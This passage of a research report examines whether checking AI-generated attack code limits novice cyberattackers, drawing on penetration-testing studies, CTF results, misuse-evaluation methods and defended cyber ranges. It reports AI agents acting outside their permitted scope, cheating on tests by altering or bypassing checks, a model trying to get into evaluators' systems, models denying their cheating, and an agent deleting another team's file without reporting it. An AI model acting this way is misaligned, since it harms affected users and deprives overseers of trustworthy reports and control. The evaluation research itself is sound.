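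Some of the most important errors involved things the agent hadn't found. One tester accepted its conclusion that there was no way further into the network and stopped. Another received a similar assessment, told the agent to search more widely, and later reached the internal systems. No error message or flag shows when such an assessment is wrong. The second tester had enough experience to doubt it, but a novice would have had much less reason to.

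## Security tests with agents that run their own code

The penetration testers' agents could run commands and repair their own code, so the testers rarely had to fix a script that crashed. The testers still had to make harder judgements, such as whether to believe an agent that said it could get no further into the network. Tests with agents give some idea of how much checking the agents take over from the user, and whether a novice could do the rest.

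### What an agent can check by itself

Suppose someone asks an agent for a script that adds up the sales in a folder of files. The agent writes and runs the script, which stops because one file has no "price" column. The agent reads the error message, opens the file, finds that the column has another name, changes the script and runs it again. It continues until the script finishes and passes a test, either supplied by the user or written by the agent. The user may never learn that earlier versions failed.

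In the cost model, the agent takes over most of the repair time and much of the checking time. It also notices most faults that give a visible sign. Let *q* be the share of faults that do so, and suppose the agent fixes all of them. The novice then has to spot only the silent failures, and he notices one in five. The chance that a part works is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*))

The model still gets 60% of parts right on the first try. If half the faults are visible, the novice finishes a five-part project 42% of the time, compared with 33% when he did all the checking. If nine in ten are visible, he finishes 85% of the time. So the agent's benefit depends heavily on how many faults are visible.

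An agent that runs its attack code may still not be able to tell whether the attack succeeded, reached the right system or was noticed. It may report success when the attack failed, because its test checked the wrong thing. It may have reached the wrong system, since a command can run just as well on a neighbouring machine. The attack may also have been noticed without producing an error message, since a defender who is watching an intruder has no reason to alert him.

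Penetration testers' complaints seem to change in this direction as they leave more to the model. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for this work in the past year. The table compares people who mainly used a model for help with single steps with people who gave it a goal and let it plan and act. Each person could name up to two frequent problems.

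| Frequent problem | Help with single steps (18 people) | Whole goal left to the model (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack code that doesn't work reliably | 39% | 18% |
| Misunderstanding the target or what to try next | 56% | 28% |
| Wrong technical judgements | 17% | 33% |
| Going beyond the permitted scope or safety limits | 6% | 43% |

People who delegate more are less likely to name unreliable code as a problem and more likely to name wrong judgements and overstepping. But 18 people is a small sample, and each person could name at most two problems, so those who didn't name unreliable code could name more of the others.

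Ordinary use of coding agents has also shifted away from debugging. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Part of the fall may come from people using the agent for other work, since the share devoted to writing and data analysis roughly doubled.

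*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 student hacking competition in which teams that used agents completed more of the challenges that needed repeated testing than teams that directed a model step by step. But the organisers gave bonus credit for autonomous approaches, so the more ambitious teams may have chosen agents.

### The RAND challenges again

Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Almost nobody in the trial had finished the harder chains in eight hours. The agents solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each, and the model fees for all of them totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had little to do except step in when a program stopped responding.

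Researchers ran this re-test themselves instead of recruiting novices. Two of them had also worked on the human trial, so they knew the challenges and could probably recognize progress. A beginner might wait an hour on a hung process, or stop an agent that was still making progress. A beginner would also have to install Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find this daunting, although a chatbot can explain how to do it.

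The re-test had no control group, so it measured what the agents could do, not how much they helped anyone. The human trial provides a rough baseline, since almost nobody in it finished the harder chains without AI. Novices would therefore have a large net uplift even if they finished only half as often as the researchers did.

We can't credit all of this improvement to agents checking their own work, because the models were also newer. The live CTF better separates the effect of self-checking from the effect of newer models, because its players and agents had the same models. The best agent still outscored nearly all the players.

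In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. This means that not every run started from an untouched system. Sperisen and colleagues treat reusing progress this way as a danger in itself, because agents could exploit systems that an earlier intruder had partly broken into. It could also help a novice who gives up on one agent and has a better one finish the job.

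The challenges had a visible answer and no active defenders, so a novice would not have had to judge whether a success was real or whether anyone had noticed the attack. On tasks like these, checking probably does not cancel the uplift AI gives to novices who have an agent.

### Beginners who direct agents

Anthropic's sessions give some idea of how beginners manage an agent in ordinary work. A model read each session and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends on the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner, and an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert.

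Novice sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The relative gap was wider in sessions that hit problems such as errors or failed tests, where novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

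This finding, from people who had an agent to do the debugging, supports the third claim, that the burden hinders novices more. But the method accounts for part of the result. The rating depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify, so people who checked little were more likely to count as novices. Verified success required evidence such as a passing test, saved changes in a project's history or the user's explicit confirmation, and a beginner may leave no such evidence even when the program works. On a looser measure, novices at least partly succeeded 77% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher did so 91% to 92% of the time.

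Success depended less on a person's job than on how well they understood the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. If the same holds for attacks, being unable to program will hinder an attacker less than a poor understanding of the target systems. For example, a former bank clerk might direct an agent well in a payment fraud but badly in an attack inside the bank's computer network.

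Hardly anyone has studied a beginner using an agent for hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one undergraduate through ten beginner-to-hard CTF challenges over almost a year. She had six years' experience running and engineering computer systems but had never done a CTF or a penetration test. The agent gave her an overview of unfamiliar work and let her try many strategies quickly, but it also raised problems of trust and dependency. She co-wrote the study, and the tools date from around the end of 2024, so it is mainly useful for describing how such a person gets started.

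### Testers with an agent, and the agent alone

Yu and colleagues' controlled study shows what experienced people can add to an AI agent. Participants with AI used Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran this setup once with no one directing it. Experts scored each valid finding from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to 8, for complete control of a system.

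| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached internal systems | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The tester with AI outscored the matched partner in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone without AI had the highest score, 158. The agent alone scored more than the average tester with AI but never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept working on one web application, where it found many flaws, but none led deeper into the network. When another agent stalled on the same application, its user told it to return to a different one, and it reached the internal systems. Twelve of the 13 AI users who reached those systems got in that way.

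A novice needs no training to tell an agent to try something else, and an impatient one might do so by accident. Other decisions needed more knowledge. One tester knew from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the problem, changed its approach and eventually took full control of an internal machine.

The testers intervened 1,131 times. Just over half the time, the agent had paused for an answer. About a quarter of the answers approved a proposal, which anyone can do, but about half told the agent what to do next. Testers who intervened more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70), though a successful attack also creates more occasions to intervene. One tester intervened 14 times and scored 12, while another, whose agent processed a similar amount of text, intervened 83 times and scored 135.

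None of the 40 participants was a novice. Twenty-six had sustained or extensive experience, 12 had an established record of hands-on testing, and two had at least worked on practical projects. A novice who left the agent to work unattended might get roughly the same result as the agent did alone, which was many findings but no deep access. But a single unattended run is weak evidence for this, and seven of the 20 testers with AI didn't get deep access either.

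Even experienced users let mistakes through. One agent described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had shown that anyone could use it to take over an account. One tester submitted a report that named the wrong machine as the source of some login details. Agents also left out earlier results until testers reminded them to look.

Some of these mistakes were easy to correct. When one tester asked the agent to review its report, the agent found inconsistencies, ran the test again and updated the details. A novice could make the same request but would find it harder to check a report himself against the evidence, which in this study was often spread over several files.

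In the survey, 74.8% of AI users said they substantially verified a model's output before building on it. Of those who answered about confirming a flaw and its impact, only 37% thought models could do this with little or no human checking. The respondents' accounts of their own checking habits may not match what they do. Players in the live CTF also said they preferred to understand commands before running them, but they rarely waited to do so.

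There were 505 attempts to act outside the permitted scope with AI, compared with 8 without it. Four testers accounted for 87% of the 505, but even excluding them and their matched partners, 11 of the 16 remaining AI users overstepped at least once, compared with 2 of 16 people without AI. In one case, an agent listed testing a forbidden network as an option, and the tester selected it. The agent treated this as permission and continued even after recognising that the network was out of scope. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes agents taking unauthorised actions online in a UK evaluation.

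A criminal still has reasons to care which machines his agent touches, even though he has no permitted scope. Each extra machine gives someone another chance to notice him and may belong to an organisation he didn't mean to attack. The testers were told clearly where the agent could go, but most of those using AI still failed to keep it there. A novice who can't tell one part of a network from another would probably do worse.

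### Did agents help experts or beginners more?

The Hack The Box competition covered a wider range of skill. SecurityBrief UK's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) summarised its results as good for experienced teams and bad for beginners, but Hack The Box's own briefing, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, reports more mixed results. It compares teams that used agents under human supervision with human-only teams on 36 challenges and then repeats the comparison for the highest-ranked teams.

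| Teams compared | Solve rate with agents, relative to human-only teams | Speed with agents, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The solve rates look like skill levelling, while the speeds look like the opposite. Both can happen in the same competition because the best teams had few or no challenges left to solve. The top human-only team solved all 36, and the top team with agents solved 32, so teams at that level can improve mainly by finishing sooner. Weaker teams can improve by solving challenges they would otherwise have failed.

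The evidence that agents hindered weaker teams is also about speed. SecurityBrief UK reports that lower-performing teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without them and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The loops resemble the "rabbit holes" in the live CTF and were probably a real problem, but the 12.5% figure doesn't show that agents reduced what weaker teams could solve. Hack The Box calculated speed only from teams that solved a challenge, so the AI group may look slower only because more of its weak teams finished, as with the finishing times in RAND's human trial.

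Hack The Box calls the gains of entry-level users a "productivity illusion" because these users lack the knowledge to verify the agent's output. But in the competition, a correct flag counted whether or not the user understood it. The illusion would arise in work without a flag to check against, where a beginner could mistake a plausible report for a finished job.

These figures are weak evidence about novices. Teams chose whether to use agents, and those able to set one up in November 2025 were probably more technical or more committed than casual entrants. More than half of the human-only teams that tried a challenge solved none, which lowers the human-only average. Hack The Box also grouped teams by final rank rather than prior skill, so a middling team with an excellent agent would count as elite. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI group had only six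 of the 120 teams that used agents.

The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells security training and the briefing advises employers to adopt AI and train people to direct it. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the 4.1 figure, because the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the quality of the teams' agents.

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag competition in San Francisco where, in 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. A year later, 16 teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated the process. When agents can solve nearly every challenge, a team's own skill should matter less, at least on tasks with a visible answer.

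### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent that works until a test passes can pass it without doing what the user wanted. For example, an agent asked to repair a backup program might change the test so that it no longer checks whether anyone can restore the files. Researchers call this cheating or "reward hacking", but they don't necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on groups of agents using six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. A novice who asks an agent to keep going until the test passes gives it much the same instruction.

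Agents also cheat in hacking tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks and audited each run. Without instructions against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In some of the other passes, they had found a published solution online. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

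Unaudited scores may therefore overstate what agents could do against a real system, which has no published solution. Xi and colleagues guarded against this in the student competition by awarding points for a flag only if the team's records showed how the team had found it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% to 14.1% for four of them, each across 475 runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its estimates as minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. An attacker's agent that did the same when it couldn't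 solve a task could expose the attacker.

Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the records of runs before publishing results, which slows them down. A novice has the same records but may not understand them. A second agent could review the work, but in Vaid's experiments 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the same cheat.

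More recent figures vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates may not carry over to everyday work or to attacks.

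One of Gray Swan's examples shows why a beginner could miss such a fault. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The user would have seen the extra space and no error message. Only someone who knew how the teams used the storage would have thought to check whether anything was missing.

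AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that training methods matter a lot. The extra checking that cheating requires could therefore shrink quickly for users of some models and persist for others. InternetUA reports that several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst in Gray Swan's test. Criminals may prefer such models because the developer can't cut off their access. A low-skill attacker who chooses one may get an agent whose reports need more checking than he can do.

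## What misuse evaluations count and what they miss

A misuse evaluation can mislead if it scores something a model can produce without making any attacker more capable, much as a test can mislead if an agent can pass it by cheating.

### From a compliant answer to a successful attack

Suppose researchers ask a model for help with harmful tasks and it complies 100 times. They can apply increasingly strict measures to the same answers. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each answer goes to a different novice, who gets no second answer and can't repair the code.

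| Measure | Answers that pass | What stops the others |
|---|---|---|
| The model complied | 100 | |
| The code looks right to a reviewer | 85 | Missing parts and obvious mistakes |
| The code runs | 65 | Error messages |
| It does the task in a test | 40 | Silent failures |
| A novice completes the task with it | 20 | Trouble setting it up, fitting it to the target or judging the result |
| The attack succeeds against a defended target | 4 | Detection, or differences between the target and the test system |

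The figures from 100 down to 40 measure the model's output, and only the 20 and the 4 measure what somebody achieved with it. If 8 out of 100 similar novices complete the task without a model, the net uplift is 12 percentage points.

The gross uplift is harder to find. Suppose an expert could repair 35 of the 60 answers that failed the test and help the novices set up the code. Then 75 novices would finish, and the gross uplift would be 67 points. The verification burden would account for 55 of those points, leaving a net uplift of 12. An evaluation that stopped at the test would report 40 working answers, or 32 points above the baseline, which is less than half the gross uplift and more than twice the net uplift.

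Many safety tests cover only the top rows of the table. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely measure what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. In other evaluations, experts read the answers. Google, for example, had specialists judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A specialist can reject an obviously bad answer, but some faults in code appear only when somebody runs it.

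In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) scored models separately for how willing they were to help and how well they did the work. Without separate scores, a model that agrees to everything but gets nothing right could look as dangerous as one that is willing and capable. The researchers also altered the five security exercises they used, to reduce bias from familiar material.

Even a working answer to a single task is weak evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, cite a benchmark on which models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20% to 40% on multi-step adversarial tasks. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) uses the same benchmark to argue that performance on isolated tasks poorly predicts end-to-end completion.

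### Novices with model-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study by Che, Poveda and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, examined more than the model's output. It used eight tasks that a low-skill attacker might attempt. The researchers divided each task into steps, and experts confirmed that the steps were feasible.

The researchers first tested ten models from mid-2025. The models rarely refused, and most produced functionally complete code. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with model-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

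A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because there were only about 13 attempts at each task.

The human part of the study measures something between whether code works in a test and whether a novice completes the task. The novices had to use the code themselves, so the result includes some of the work of checking it. This makes it evidence of net uplift and evidence against the claim that checking cancels everything novices gain. But the main result is how many steps the novices reached, and a person who reaches the fourth of six steps instead of the third still has no working attack.

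Weaker participants seemed to gain more. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this apparent skill levelling could be chance. If the researchers ranked people by their results without the code, the lower group would include some who had just had a bad session and would tend to do better the next time even without help.

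### Getting further without finishing

Two biology studies from February 2026 show how much the choice of measure can matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no written procedures and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to leading models as well as the internet.

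Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). But the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. The only exception was the final step of one task. The models therefore appeared to help when judged by steps completed, but not when judged by completions of the whole sequence.

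The trial had too few completions to rule out a real gain. Its confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. People who get further may also finish if they have more than eight weeks, as a patient attacker would.

The trial also found a problem similar to the verification burden. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. On one task in particular, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The models sped up the novices' requests without making them better at judging whether those requests were right. Experience seems to have lowered their opinion of the models, which they thought were less helpful in week eight than in week two. People without models came to think that models would have helped them more.

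The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), took place entirely on computers. It compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who worked without AI.

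But the models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so a novice who copied the model's answer might often have done better. Zhang and colleagues think the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have. Some may also have rejected correct answers, much as the technology specialists at the British financial firm made good drafts worse. The models' own scores therefore overstated what the novices achieved with them, even though the novices' uplift was large.

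The most obvious of the many differences between the two studies is what counted as success. In six of Zhang and colleagues' eight task sets, people only had to choose or write a short answer, whereas in the laboratory study they had to make something work with their hands. Hacking is between the two. It takes no manual skill, and an agent can do much of it, so the laboratory result is a poor reason to expect no uplift. But unlike a answer to a question, an attack also has to work in an environment that the attacker can't fully see. Neither the 4.16 figure nor the near-equal completion rates can substitute for a security trial.

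### When a low score is misleading

An evaluation can also make a model look less useful than it is. In the invented table, each novice got one answer and had no way to improve it. Suppose instead that an agent can run the code and repair 45 of the 60 failed answers. Then 85 answers work, and perhaps 70 novices complete the task because the agent also sets up the code. The 40 working answers in the original test were twice the number of novices who succeeded with a single answer, but only a little over half the number who could succeed with an agent.

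Some evaluations allow only one answer. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon gave its model 40 public capture-the-flag challenges and measured the share it solved in a single response. This score was only part of Amazon's assessment, which also included studies with human experts. On its own, the score would provide little evidence of how much the model could help a user who can report an error and ask again, or who has an agent to do so.

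The length of a test also affects its results. AISI ran seven models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network and a 7-step one on an industrial control system. It varied how many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, each attempt could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign that the gains were levelling off. The longer runs took more money but no extra technical skill from the person running the model, so a test with a low token limit can miss uplift that is available to any novice who can pay.

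Scores also go out of date quickly. With the 10-million-token limit, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run in that study reached 22 steps. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack.

Compliance counts mostly overstate what a novice can do with a chat assistant, because they leave out faults in the generated code. Tests that allow one attempt and no execution mostly understate what the same novice can do with an agent. A single evaluation may have both problems, and an evaluator can't tell from the score which is larger, so adding a fixed margin won't correct it.

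### Targets with nobody defending them

Even a test that runs a capable agent for a long time usually has a passive target. In an ordinary CTF, nobody watches the system, blocks the player or repairs the flaw during the exercise. Larger simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, often have the same limitation. In mid-2026, AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that setting off alerts did not lower an agent's score.

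A test that ignores detection can understate how much checking an agent and its user would need in a real attack. Sperisen and colleagues, whose agents solved all the challenges from RAND's human trial, call for future evaluations to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how much difference a defender makes by running an attacking agent against simulated networks, then repeating some of the attacks with AI agents defending the same networks. The attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100% across exercises without defenders, and from 0% to 55% with them. In one military exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an agent did. In a simulated company, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and made the attacker three times slower.

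These figures probably overstate what defenders achieve in most organisations. Some of the best results came from a defending agent that had full control of every machine on the network and was active from the start of the attack. Few small firms have anything like that. An attacker with many possible targets can also look for those with no defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for a company that supplies cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in more elaborate tests.

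A defender can also fail because of its own mistakes. In the simulated company, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defence.

Stronger security controls may no longer stop the best agents when no one is actively defending the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has stronger controls than AISI's earlier company network and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two models solved it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A novice with unrestricted access to such a model would have little code left to debug. Most of the remaining work would be choosing a target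 and noticing the consequences.

In all these tests the attacking agent worked alone, so they don't show whether an expert would direct it better than a novice against an active defender. Experts might notice signs of detection sooner and tell the agent to stop, which would make their advantage over novices larger than in an ordinary CTF. But a defender that reacts within minutes might leave neither experts nor novices time to help.

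### Where AI lowers an attacker's costs

A test score would be more useful if it showed which part of an attacker's work a model makes easier. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to do this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose a set of typical attacks to represent them. For each stage of an attack, they ask how much time, effort and knowledge it normally requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. They then look for bottlenecks, the stages difficult enough to hold attackers back, and design tests to see whether AI reduces the time, effort or knowledge those stages require.

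Checking fits this framework because it takes time, effort and knowledge, and because unreliable code is hard to use against many targets. The researchers also propose comparing how quickly a person with a model and one without finish a stage, which would include the time spent on faulty code.

The tests measured only what an early Gemini model could do alone. It attempted 50 new challenges, with up to 30 commands per attempt and no human user. It solved 12 at least once, and 16% of its 1,270 attempts succeeded. These results don't show how long a novice would take to check the model's work, or whether an expert could fix a failed attempt.

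The model's failures suggest that the difference could be large. It often made small mistakes in commands, such as using an option that a program didn't have. A skilled person could correct many of these in seconds, and even a novice might paste the error message back into the chat. The model also fell back on generic approaches or kept trying slight variations of a failed approach, much like the "rabbit holes" that trapped novices in the live CTF. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not significantly assist high-impact attacks. That may well have been true of such an old model, but the test is weak evidence for it because no users took part.

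Retries also make the score harder to interpret. The model solved one easy challenge in 44% of attempts, so a novice who could try several times would probably succeed. On a real target, the novice might not get extra attempts or a flag showing which one had worked.

Some challenges did include automated monitoring, which gives a rare measure of what happens when a failure is hard to see. In one, the model had to find a flag without setting off a monitoring system. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the monitoring worked, but in only 5% when it couldn't. A second task had a similar drop, from 44% to 10%. But with a different monitoring tool, the rate was 10% either way. The results come from one model and a few tasks, but they fit the idea that an agent can correct its work only when it can tell what went wrong.

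### From benchmark scores to expected damage

Murray and colleagues try to go all the way from a test score to the harm that attackers cause. Their report covers nine kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur who redirects a company's payments to espionage by a leading state. They divide each attack into steps and assume that it succeeds only if every step does. For an attack with *n* steps, the chance of success is

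P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given step *n* − 1)

Each probability depends on the hardest task a model can solve on either Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. A higher benchmark score can so raise the estimated chance that an attacker gets through a step.

The weakest step is converting scores to probabilities. No data show how much an attacker's success changes when a model solves a harder benchmark task, so the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates about ransomware attacks on small firms. The experts discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Each had to make 50 estimates for this scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one real expert reviewed its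 answers.

The estimates reflect checking only to the extent that each expert imagines it. One expert might picture an attacker who repairs every fault in the code, while another pictures one who misses half of them. The method assumes that attackers make full use of AI, which would push the estimates towards gross uplift. Because the method multiplies the probabilities of the steps, lowering each of six estimates from 90% to 80% to allow for bad checking would roughly halve the chance of success.

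The report's only explicit sign of a verification burden is "operational friction", meaning that AI tools hinder or mislead their users. The imaginary experts mentioned it in two scenarios where current AI lowered the estimated damage, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. This is the reverse of what we would expect from a verification burden, since skilled groups should be best at catching a model's mistakes. Murray and colleagues explain that part of the fall in estimated damage is an artefact, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

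Current AI raised the estimated damage most for the amateur who redirects payments. The reasons given were mostly about writing personal emails and collecting information on the victims, which leaves the amateur little code to check. This suggests that checking may matter least in this kind of attack, but the estimates are a language model's guesses. Across all nine scenarios, they did not consistently favour either low-skill or high-skill attackers.

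The imaginary experts also doubted that attackers would try more often. The number of attempts per attacker did not account for most of the change in damage in any scenario. The experts cited the risk of being caught and the lack of infrastructure, both of which would also limit a novice's retries.

The language model's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the one scenario that both assessed, the experts predicted a much larger rise in total damage, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

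Two of the method's simplifications also hide how much work checking takes. The method treats every step as either a success or a failure, so it can't represent a step that works but leaves a trace that exposes the attacker later. It also leaves out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Asking the experts for two estimates at each step, one for a user who catches every fault and one for a typical user, would at least show what they assume about checking.

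### What an evaluation should record

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the user adds anything or gets in the way, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. Adding a group of novices with an expert checker would also measure how much the difficulty of checking code limits novices.

Evaluations should report end-to-end completion as the main result and progress on single steps separately. Aguirre and colleagues did this in RAND's trial, where gains on early questions rarely led to more completed chains. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift as the completion rate with the model divided by the rate without it. This ratio is easy to understand but unstable when few people finish. If 3% of people finish with or without a model, a trial with 40 people in each group has about a one-in-five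 chance that nobody finishes without it and somebody does with it. The ratio would then be infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability, even though the model had no effect. Reporting how many people finished in each group avoids this confusion.

They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If 5% of people finish unaided, a trial needs about 76 people in each group to detect a rise to 25%, almost exactly the size of the laboratory trial. Detecting a rise to 10% would take more than 700 in each group. A fairly small trial can therefore rule out very large uplift, but a result of "no significant difference" may not rule out a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing directly whether the effect is small enough to be acceptable.

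Researchers should record checking time separately from the time spent writing requests, waiting and repairing. Screen recordings made this possible in METR's trial of experienced developers.

A check may be quick only because somebody didn't read the code, so the evaluation also has to count undetected faults. Researchers could ask participants whether they think their code works, and how sure they are, before revealing the result. The share of faulty code that people accept would directly estimate the chance of missing a fault, which was an invented number in the cost model. In tests with agents, researchers could ask the user the same questions after the agent reports success. They should also include some tasks that don't reveal a flag, since a flag shows participants that the code worked.

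Evaluations should separately record how many attempts each person made, whether later attempts repeated the same mistake, and whether any failed attempt would have alerted a defender. Two novices who both finish on the tenth attempt would get the same score in a CTF, even if one set off an alert on the second attempt and the other never did. Against a defended target, only the novice who never set off an alert would be likely to finish.

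Finally, the evaluation should give each person a short test of programming and security before the trial, and separately record their experience with AI. Self-reported labels are hard to compare. Che and colleagues' novices, the two-year practitioners in the reverse-engineering study and an undergraduate who has run computer systems for six years may have little in common. The trial should also include experts who do the same tasks with the same model.

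## What reports of real attacks show

Real attackers choose their own targets, have no time limit and can quit whenever they like. If checking code holds low-skill attackers back, reports should show them leaving broken tools behind, picking easy targets and giving up when something fails. If it doesn't, reports should show more of them completing intrusions. Both patterns can appear together, because someone who abandons nine broken attempts may get in on the tenth. Picking easy targets is weak evidence by itself, since skilled criminals do it too.

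### Early signs of a limit

Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, reports on attempts to get malware from AI by Marcus Hutchins, the malware researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017. When Hutchins posed as a beginner, he tended to get programs that didn't work. When he posed as someone of middling skill, he got malware that relied on very common methods, which antivirus software was likely to catch. As himself, he worked a little faster but found nothing he couldn't have found without AI.

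The middling result is a silent failure, since such malware may run perfectly until it meets a victim's defences. But Hutchins was one expert pretending to be a beginner, and the article doesn't say which models he used or how often he tried. A real beginner might have kept trying for weeks. In the same interview, in April 2026, Hutchins also said that language models can't truly reason and that autonomous attacks still needed people to direct them. But that month Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company by itself. His test is probably better evidence about asking a model for a piece of malware than about leaving an agent to work on its own.

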